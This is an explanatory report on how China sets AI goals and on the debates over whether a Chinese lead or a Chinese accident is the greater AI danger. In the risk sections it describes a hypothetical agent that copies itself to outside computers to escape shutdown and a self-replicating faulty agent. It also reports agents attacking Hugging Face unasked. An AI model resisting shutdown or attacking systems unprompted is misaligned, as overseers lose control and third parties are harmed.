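# China's technological ambitions and the risks of advanced AI

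## How China sets technology goals, and which AI risks are at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human skill or judgement, such as recognising a face, driving a car or writing a computer program. China and the United States are its two leading developers. China's leaders see AI as a means to economic growth, national power and self-reliance, meaning freedom from foreign suppliers who might cut them off. Scientists and officials in both countries fear that the most advanced systems could do damage on a very large scale if they malfunction, or if they are used by criminals or in a war. China's goals affect that danger by influencing how fast companies build such systems, how much care they take and who controls the systems.

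### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government, and the two are so interwoven that writers on China often call them the Party-state. General Secretary Xi Jinping leads the Party, along with the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, and its smaller Standing Committee. The leaders set up Party commissions for fields they care about. These are committees of top officials, each with an agency as its permanent office. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, heads the government and issues the big development plans, while the ministries and agencies below it write nearly all the detailed rules. The analyst Matt Sheehan describes this structure in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and places the real power with the Party, which works through its commissions and through Party committees inside the state bodies.

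Four agencies do most of the central work on AI.

| Agency | Ordinary job | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; has wide power over funding | Coordinates the other ministries; leads AI Plus, the national programme to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs industrial policy | Promotes AI in industry; its institutes test and certify products |
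| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research; serves as office of the Party's science commission | Led the 2017 AI plan; advises the leadership on where the science is going |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates the internet and data; serves as office of the Party's cyberspace commission | Writes and enforces most binding rules on AI |

The most influential of these agencies has changed over time. The science ministry led from 2017 and the cyberspace regulator from 2020. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders saw how far behind they were and gave the NDRC the job of coordinating the other agencies. They never announced that job, and Sheehan admits that outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works.

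*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes these swings to leaders' confidence. They court companies for the sake of growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. This account is neat but rests on only a few swings. The paper itself notes that it fits less well in 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released a model close to the American best while the Chinese economy stayed weak.

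Provinces and cities carry out much of what the central government asks for, often with their own money. Their share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

In April 2025 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI. He called for self-reliance and a strong orientation toward applications, according to a translation of the official report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, reports that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong promptly called special meetings to declare their support, a ritual known as *biaotai*. Declaring support requires very little of an official, and what happens next depends on budgets and careers. The 2017 AI plan is the best-documented case of this.

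### One goal on its way down

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and to lead in some AI technologies by 2025. By 2030, China's AI theories, technologies and applications were to reach world-leading levels, and the country was to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The targets for the size of the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had too few top researchers.

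A goal like that gives local officials almost no practical guidance, so the next step was to break it up. The State Council set up an implementation office under the science ministry, and 15 other agencies joined it, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018); the Chinese military had three organisations in the office. The science ministry also gathered an advisory committee of senior academics and company executives. Its members included the computer-vision specialist Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo at the April 2025 session.

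Facial recognition shows how the rest of the chain worked. In the 2017 plan, the State Council asked for biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products", but set no numerical targets for them. The industry ministry set them that December in a three-year action plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020, systems working in "complex dynamic scenes" should detect more than 97 per cent of faces and recognise more than 90 per cent correctly. The action plan also set targets for speech recognition, Chinese-English translation and the market share of smart televisions. The NDRC included facial recognition among the subjects for its 2018 AI projects. At the bottom of the chain, a district branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan, about $437,000, on person-tracking software for its cameras.

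That purchase appears in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), the most useful description of the mechanism. The plan is more a wish list than a blueprint, with hundreds of entries, from swarm intelligence to smart fisheries, and no instructions for most of them. Local officials seeking promotion pick what their district could plausibly do and pay for it with subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. Much of the funding system already existed. Singer and Sheehan count an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, which officials could now direct toward AI.

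By Nesta's count, more than 20 provinces had issued AI policies by the end of 2018. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, found more than 500 local policies with AI in the title by May 2023, and more than 6,000 that mentioned it. They also compared references to defence, national security and international competition in central and provincial documents, and found that the provinces put their own economies first and did not share the central government's security ambitions for AI. A strategic goal can therefore lead to a lot of activity by people who don't share it.

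This way of setting goals also leads to waste and some exaggerated claims. Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund, which foreign commentators compared with American federal research budgets. Nesta, citing a later American investigation, notes that the sum was not annual or reserved for research, and had not been paid out. Sichuan set a target for its core AI industry that was double Beijing's, though Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Nearly a decade later, in October 2026, the Party and the cabinet were still warning officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*.

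Official figures reported in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which is already above the plan's target for 2030. But this total depends on what officials count as core industry, and it can't show whether Chinese technology leads the world. It is also unclear how much credit the plan deserves. Chinese companies went on to dominate the world market for facial recognition, but the plan's drafters had already claimed a world lead in visual recognition in 2017, before any of the programmes began.

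### Where the centre steers and where it follows

Zeng (2020) takes that doubt furthest, arguing that the national plan gave national status to existing local projects, and that the people behind those projects were competing for resources with little thought of geopolitics. The government's treatment of the biggest companies fits his account. In November 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" and assigned each member a field in which it was already working: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice recognition to iFlytek. New America concluded that officials seemed keen to take credit. Scholars and companies also influence the government. In 2023 the cyberspace regulator softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars objected and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied.

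RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concludes that private firms drive most of the growth, and that state money for research, talent and computing makes them more competitive. The record supports this middle position better than either extreme. Local support has changed with the technology. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes how cities now offer computing vouchers, which cut the cost of renting processors, along with model subsidies and incentives to attract talent. The NDRC promotes national pilot bases where companies try out AI for manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, and *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that there are more than 30 of them. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) finds that the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, gives leading firms more freedom to choose their technical routes but gives local officials less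 freedom to build data centres where they like.

The central government directly controls a few areas. Chips are the clearest example, since no local subsidy could replace the advanced processors that the United States began to withhold in 2022. Beijing funds domestic chips and substitutes for the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, which dominate the American supply. It also controls military work and, more recently, company ownership. The American company Meta bought Manus, a developer of AI agents, for $2 billion in December 2025, and Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the completed sale the following April.

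DeepSeek has moved closer to the state. A hedge fund started it as a side project and kept state money out. After its success in 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its investors, and some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports. By 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The magazine attributes DeepSeek's turn to state funding mainly to a shortage of computing power, which state investors could help supply, and less to any wish to align with the government.

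### Models, compute and weights

Computing power matters this much because of how developers make AI. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the process in which a computer, rather than a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them a little at a time as it works through enormous quantities of text, images or other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

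Training compute is the amount of calculation used to set a model's weights, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. China's industry ministry asked in its 2017 action plan for a chip that could do 128 trillion of these per second. A training run of 10^25 operations, for example, would take 10,000 such chips about 90 days at full speed, which is why chips, and who can buy them, are important.

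After training a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell the model's answers over the internet, or it can publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, without the developer's permission or oversight. This helps small firms and poor provinces, but it also means the developer can't recall the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

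### Five kinds of risk

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails at its job. China's industry ministry wanted medical imaging software to miss fewer than 1 per cent of cases by 2020. If hospitals used a program with a 1 per cent miss rate on a million patients who were ill, 10,000 of them would go home undiagnosed, and a bad update could triple that number before doctors noticed. A similar fault in software that runs a power grid could black out a region.

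Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI system to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards, and have it search hospital software for flaws so that they can lock the records and demand a ransom. Sheehan writes that Chinese regulators have started to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, among other dangers, in recent years.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might be told to keep an online service running. If its operators decide to shut the agent down, it might copy itself to outside computers and carry on, because a shutdown would end the service. The 2017 plan used a vague phrase for this sort of worry, translated as "robot alienation". By 2025, two bodies under the cyberspace regulator had published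 a long official list of AI risks that gives loss of human control a prominent place.

The risk of military escalation is that AI could turn a crisis into a war or make a war worse. In 2017, the State Council asked for AI to support military "command and decision-making". If such a system, analysing radar and satellite images during a stand-off over Taiwan, wrongly identified an exercise as the start of an attack, a commander with ten minutes to decide might fire first.

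The last kind of risk, concentrated political power, does not require AI to malfunction. AI can let a small group watch and govern a population with less help from other people, who might have refused. The 2017 plan states that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and calls it irreplaceable for social stability. Police could combine cameras, facial recognition and records of online messages to identify the organisers of a protest before it began. A map by MacroPolo shows that many of the local projects that followed the plan extended surveillance.

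These kinds of risk can overlap, but they need different remedies. More testing before release would reduce accidents but would not stop a government from using a reliable system to watch its critics.

### Four views of the danger

Some think a Chinese lead in AI is the main danger, because the first country to build far superior AI could gain an advantage that no rival can undo, and the Party-state would use it to extend its power. Others expect the trouble to start with an accident in China, where haste to catch up and secrecy about failures could leave a dangerous fault uncorrected. Some are less worried because they think Beijing wants useful AI for its factories and hospitals rather than superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), and so is not in the race that many in Washington imagine. Still others blame the rivalry itself, because they think each government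 is less cautious than it would otherwise be, for fear that the other will not be cautious.

Analysts disagree about Beijing's goals for AI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, has become an explicit policy goal alongside the spread of practical uses. RAND finds that discussion in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and centred on industry, and HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* similarly describes AI as an input into production. Official documents contain passages that can be cited for either view.

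Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that AI has a finish line, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. If a lead in AI fades that quickly, there is less reason to race for one, though four years could be long enough to matter in a war.

Other disagreements concern more measurable questions: how far Chinese models trail American ones and why, how they behave in safety tests, what happens once their weights are public, and whether Chinese regulators look for catastrophic risks or mainly for forbidden speech. The hardest question to settle is whether either government would slow down if the other did, and how it would know that the other had.

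## The view that a Chinese lead in AI is the main danger

Many American officials, and some of the country's leading AI executives, think the worst danger is that China gets ahead. Their argument has five steps:

1. The first country to hold sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, or at least a lasting one.
2. Beijing means to be that country.
3. The Party-state would use its lead to repress people at home, coerce other governments and break into their computer networks.
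4. China is close enough to the United States to catch up.
5. The United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead.

Critics dispute the claim about Beijing's intentions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, point out that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target. But the argument doesn't depend heavily on those intentions. A government that took the lead in AI while trying to automate its factories would hold the same technology as one that had sought the lead from the start.

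### Who makes the argument

The best-known official statement of this view is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security. The report's top recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2024), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the first atomic bomb. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

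A year later the commission asked for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, and it wanted American firms to rent out controlled chips over the internet instead of selling them, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also applied the first-mover reasoning to quantum computers, which use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, and warned of irreversible consequences if China got them first. The commission put its recommendation on the race in AI and other technologies in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell what became of the AGI programme.

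President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", as quoted in The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. OpenAI used similar language when it asked the US government to let AI companies train on copyrighted material, warning that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke object that American companies use the Chinese threat to ask for things they want anyway, including more power plants and fewer state regulations.

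The most persistent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In January 2025 he co-wrote a Wall Street Journal opinion article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, which predicted that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek's success later that month made limits on chip sales to China more important, because with enough chips China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*.

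Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the fullest statement of the case, and it consists largely of two scenarios. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres and curbs distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does none of this. Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones, but the Party-state puts them to work faster in its economy, army and hacking units, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic's bad outcome therefore requires only near-parity, not a Chinese lead.

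Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends. That is a reason to look hard at its evidence.

### What the Party-state already does with AI

The clearest evidence comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. According to Anthropic, state security agencies there combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Anthropic argues that people alone could not have carried out repression on that scale.

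The company thinks more advanced AI could remove the need for human enforcers. If a model could read every message in a province and decide whom to arrest, the state would no longer be limited by police who refuse orders, take bribes or get tired. Xinjiang shows that the Party-state is willing to use such tools, but not how much difference better ones would make. The police built this system with ordinary technology while American companies led the field, so an American lead would not by itself protect people in Xinjiang. Restricting China's access to chips might help a little more, since running models on a whole population's messages takes a lot of computing power.

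China also exports this technology, and Anthropic says it has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. But a government that is already cracking down has a reason to buy cameras, so it is hard to say how much the technology itself adds to the repression.

The evidence on hacking is more recent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it linked to the Chinese state. Its 2026 paper lists hacking governments and companies among the Party-state's current uses of AI.

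The commission's 2026 report adds that Beijing kept running influence campaigns that used AI and conducting cyber operations against critical American infrastructure while the two presidents were holding summits (quoted in Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*). China's intention to use AI against rivals is therefore much better established than its ability to win a permanent advantage with it.

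### Could a lead of months become permanent?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the strongest version of this idea a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead big enough for complete world domination. The writer Dan Wang, whose discussion appears in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways to get one. A superintelligent system might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could ever catch up.

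Self-improvement matters because it can widen the gap in ability that a lead of a few months produces. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. A country that is six months behind then has half the leader's ability. If AI systems take over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month in both countries, the follower is still six months behind, but ability now doubles six times in that period, so the leader is 64 times as capable. Amodei had this process in mind when he wrote, in a line quoted by Windows Central, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

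Even so, a follower with a steady six-month lag reaches every level six months later. For the lead to last, the leader has to pull further away or stop the follower before it catches up. Anthropic expects the leader to pull further away, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to make training efficient, and their better models then help to build the next ones. This reasoning favours whoever has the most computing power, currently the United States. It is a good argument that an American lead would grow, but a weaker one that a Chinese lead would be permanent.

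It is more doubtful whether a country could use a short lead to stop its rival. Alvin Graylin, in the Asia Society essay that disputes the idea of a finish line, argues that armies are slow to adopt new models. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, and its planners reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude for recent operations against Iran. A government that wanted to exploit a lead of a few months would have to launch an all-out attack with an untested system, against a country that could still retaliate. Anthropic replies that a regime could deploy a new capability within weeks. Graylin partly concedes this, since he says that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays than American ones. His objection therefore applies more to an American lead than to a Chinese one.

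A short lead in AI is easiest to use for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The developers of the Firefox web browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Party-state could have used the same flaws to get into American infrastructure before anyone repaired them. Graylin answers that OpenAI soon released a model about as good at this work, and that outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos. Such an advantage disappears quickly, but intruders who get into a power company's network in the meantime may stay there for years.

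Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison, and their history supports both sides. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute notes that the Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. Getting the bomb second or third mattered much less in the Cold War. On this view, the value of a lead depends on whether the two countries are fighting for survival when one of them gains it.

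Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what China would be leading in, since a country can have the best model on a test and still lack the factories, minerals, trained engineers and energy to turn it into drones. This is a fair criticism of people who treat a leaderboard as a measure of national power, but it offers Americans little reassurance, because manufacturing is China's great strength. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. It argues that China is most likely to get ahead in applications such as robots, drones and missile targeting. If that is right, the United States could fall behind in those applications even if it keeps the best models.

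A lead could also last for more ordinary reasons. Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defence, worries in a Carnegie Endowment interview about China dominating the whole "AI stack" (the chips, data centres and models that other countries use), because its models would carry the Party's values. A country that has built its public services on Chinese systems can't replace them quickly, which gives Beijing influence. That influence would fall far short of world domination, but China could gain it without superintelligence or a war.

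It is also harder to overtake a leader than to catch up with one, because a country in front has nobody to copy. Chinese developers learn from American models, train their own models on the outputs, and copy methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

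### Slowing down without falling behind

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, although he was very worried about losing the race. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside inspectors work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

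Amodei reconciles this with his view of China by treating the American lead as time to work on safety. He thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because after that Chinese projects would pass them. He writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Chinese developers could lose control of their systems, and if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will stay obedient whenever he talks about China, but Amodei considers both possibilities here.

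A longer lead would give more time, so Amodei also wants to hold China back. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he would stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He believes these measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Chhabra (2025) had already told the Senate, in testimony for Anthropic, that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

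The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. If Chinese developers gain about six months by following American companies, and those companies hold back each new model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

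A game-theory model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute is less encouraging. As The New Indian Express describes it, the outcome of a two-country race depends on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Amodei's plan matches the case in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting off its chips doesn't increase that fear. Amodei could answer that he doesn't need to change Beijing's mind if a chip shortage keeps China from overtaking the US. That would protect the American lead, but a Chinese company could still have a serious accident while in second place.

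Beijing rejected the plan. The commerce ministry compared it to the Cold War, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. His remarks first appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and reached foreign readers through Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, expects Beijing to negotiate more seriously with a rival that is well ahead. Events since then don't settle the disagreement. The US and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents while American chip controls were in force. In November, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in countries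 such as Malaysia.

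## The view that haste and secrecy make an accident in China likely

A country doesn't have to lead in AI to cause a disaster with it. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this point about China in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They drew a parallel with the Cold War, when people feared nuclear war but the worst nuclear catastrophe happened at Chernobyl, a power station in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. The reactor had a flawed design, the operators made mistakes and the government bungled the response. Drexel and Kelley think that the rivalry over AI distracts people from a similar danger, and that this danger is greatest in China.

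The accidents they have in mind don't require superintelligence. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. NotPetya, a cyberattack Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, infected computers around the world. An AI-powered attack could spread beyond its target in the same way and shut down power grids or oil pipelines. AI could also help create a new pathogen.

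### How a small fault could become a catastrophe

The argument starts with China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Drexel and Kelley think a country trying to overtake a rival will take risks that the leader would avoid. They cite Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who has said approvingly that Beijing will accept AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

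A local official who reports a problem to his superiors could lose his job, so he keeps quiet and the problem grows. The extreme case is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign in which Mao Zedong collectivised farms and had farm tools melted down for industry. Officials covered up the first signs of trouble, and an estimated 30 million people starved to death between 1959 and 1961. Officials who now seek promotion through AI projects would face the same temptation to hide a failure.

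Censorship makes it harder to learn from an accident. Drexel and Kelley compare China with Ohio, where a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023 and state legislators were working on new safety rules within months. In China, they say, such accidents seldom stay in the news, and the result is "disaster amnesia", in which the public can't demand changes and business owners have little reason to become more careful.

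Critics who might disclose failures have little protection. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley notes that the authorities harassed and detained people who raised the alarm about earlier health crises. A potential whistleblower can therefore expect to be punished severely and to change little. The public, which hears little about failures, remains optimistic about new technology and doesn't press anyone to slow down.

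Haste mainly makes an accident more likely, because people in a hurry skip tests, while hiding bad news mainly makes the accident larger. Suppose a faulty AI agent copies itself from computer to computer, and the number of infected machines doubles every six hours. If the operator raises the alarm after one day, 16 times as many machines are infected as at the start. After three days, the number is about 4,000 times as large. Censorship also makes a second accident more likely, because other developers never hear about the fault.

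CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, classifies crises by how well a state can cope with them. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of government, and it causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage because the state at first can't manage its effects or manages them badly. An existential risk would overwhelm every state. The same fault could therefore be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another that responds badly.

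Drexel and Withers write that there is an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China. They give three reasons: the Party's push to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. Only the first is about haste, so their claim could be true even if Chinese developers had no more accidents than American ones, provided more of the Chinese accidents became catastrophes.

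Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objection that China regulates AI more willingly than the United States does. They reply that many of China's rules exist to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the regime. They also address the objection that Chinese models are less capable and therefore less dangerous. They reply that developers can copy or steal an advanced model and strip out its safety features, so a country may acquire a dangerous capability before it could develop one itself.

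Their remedies fit the argument less well. Drexel told Webster that the United States should monitor Chinese AI laboratories, as it has monitored Chinese biological, nuclear and space activities, and should keep limiting China's access to advanced chips. A chip shortage could make an accident less severe by making Chinese models weaker, but it could also make an accident more likely if countries that are behind take more risks.

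In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel used the argument to support a larger American lead. He called China's "deficient safety culture" probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk, ahead of weak diplomatic agreements or industry forums. On this view, spreading American AI around the world might do more for safety than a limited agreement with Beijing. That conclusion depends on American developers being considerably more careful than Chinese ones.

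*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says people use a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established safety limits, and it cites the Foreign Affairs article among works on that race. The criticism is harsh for the 2023 article, which asked American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work and to promote global standards. It fits *Promethean Rivalry* better, since that work urges Washington to extend its lead as far as possible and to talk less about risks abroad.

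CNAS has since put more weight on other dangers. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) is mostly about what the Party-state might deliberately do with AI and about the spread of Chinese models abroad.

### The record in medicine, genetics and transport

No AI disaster has happened in China, so the argument depends on other kinds of disasters. In the 1990s, at least a million Chinese people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers, and many won promotion even after the cover-up became known. The case is strong evidence that officials hide bad news, but Drexel and Kelley don't describe it as involving any rush to develop a new technology.

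Haste also played no part in their account of SARS, a respiratory disease that broke out in China in 2002. The government concealed the outbreak for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. Beijing then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up.

COVID-19 tested that reform. Doctors recorded the first case in Wuhan in December 2019, and the government acknowledged on 20 January 2020 that the virus could pass between people. By then seven million people had left the city. The authorities harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to warn the public. Drexel and Kelley accuse the government of lying to the World Health Organization.

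They present this as the same failure again, but their own dates suggest some improvement. The delay fell from about four months to at most about seven weeks, although the two periods don't measure quite the same thing. The shorter delay was still too long for a virus that spread so quickly, and it would be even less adequate for an AI agent that can attack another company's computers within hours.

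Drexel and Kelley add that COVID-19 may have begun with a laboratory accident, and that Beijing won't release the information needed to find out. If the pandemic did begin that way, it would be by far the most important case of a high-technology accident in China. Without that information, COVID-19 supports only the part of their argument about concealment.

Haste is much clearer in the case of He Jiankui, a scientist who secretly altered human embryos and produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, but he probably failed and may have left them more vulnerable to influenza and other diseases. The secrecy was his own, though, and officials did not cover up the experiment as they had the early SARS cases. He received praise in China at first, but outrage abroad led the government to turn against him, and he went to prison. After his release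 he returned to research, and Drexel and Kelley say that new Chinese legislation still has loopholes for similar experiments.

Foreign scientists could judge He Jiankui's work once they knew about it, and Beijing cared what they thought. Many Chinese AI models are open-weight, so foreign researchers can likewise find at least some of the faults that a Chinese newspaper couldn't report, but they can't see what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

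Two more cases come from transport. In the 1990s China rushed into launching satellites for foreign customers, and in 1996 a rocket crashed into a Chinese town, killing an unknown number of people. In 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, and the wreckage was buried. After a public outcry the government found scapegoats and announced reforms. Drexel and Kelley say that the reforms had limited effects on public safety, but they don't give the railway accident rates from before and after the collision that are needed to support this claim.

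The same gap weakens the historical argument as a whole. Drexel and Kelley chose these cases because they went badly, and one could compile a similar list for any large country over 60 years. Their own article mentions the derailment in Ohio. To show that haste makes accidents more common in China, they would need to compare rates in the two countries, such as deaths per million flights or per thousand chemical plants. They would also have to include industries where China may have a good record, such as civil aviation. The cases are much stronger evidence that secrecy makes accidents bigger. In three of the worst, contaminated blood, SARS and COVID-19, officials suppressed warnings while the infection spread.

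### An optimistic public and its licensed critics

In a survey that the polling company Ipsos published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the highest share of any country in the survey. Only 35 per cent of Americans agreed. Most people had not yet used a chatbot such as ChatGPT when they answered, so the survey is a poor guide to what either public thinks now.

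The gap is large, but it is weak evidence of danger. Kelley says that optimism alone doesn't make China more dangerous, and that the problem is what produces it. She and Drexel blame censorship. But they also say that China escaped from poverty during a period of rapid technological progress, which would give people a good reason to like new technology even with a free press. The survey can't separate the two explanations. It also measured public opinion, which has little influence on how engineers test a model, and American pessimism about AI didn't stop American companies from developing it quickly.

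The claim that China lacks critics has held up less well. In 2023 Drexel described Chinese writers on AI safety as somewhat peripheral, with unclear influence. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment reported that the way China's AI community viewed and discussed safety had changed significantly over the previous two years. By 2025 there was a China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment finds their claim to government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

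State media also print warnings. In a Global Times commentary, a scholar at a Chinese institute for international relations wrote about how to avoid a "Chernobyl moment" in AI, using the same comparison as Drexel and Kelley. He wanted developers of the most powerful models to publish standard safety reports, outside bodies to check them, and regulators to establish quickly who was responsible after a serious accident.

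These people are insiders, and that limits what they can do. Xue can warn the cabinet about a danger before anything happens, which few outside critics in any country can do. But he seems less likely to publicly contradict officials who are hiding an accident, and Drexel and Kelley worry most about hidden accidents.

### The American incidents of 2026

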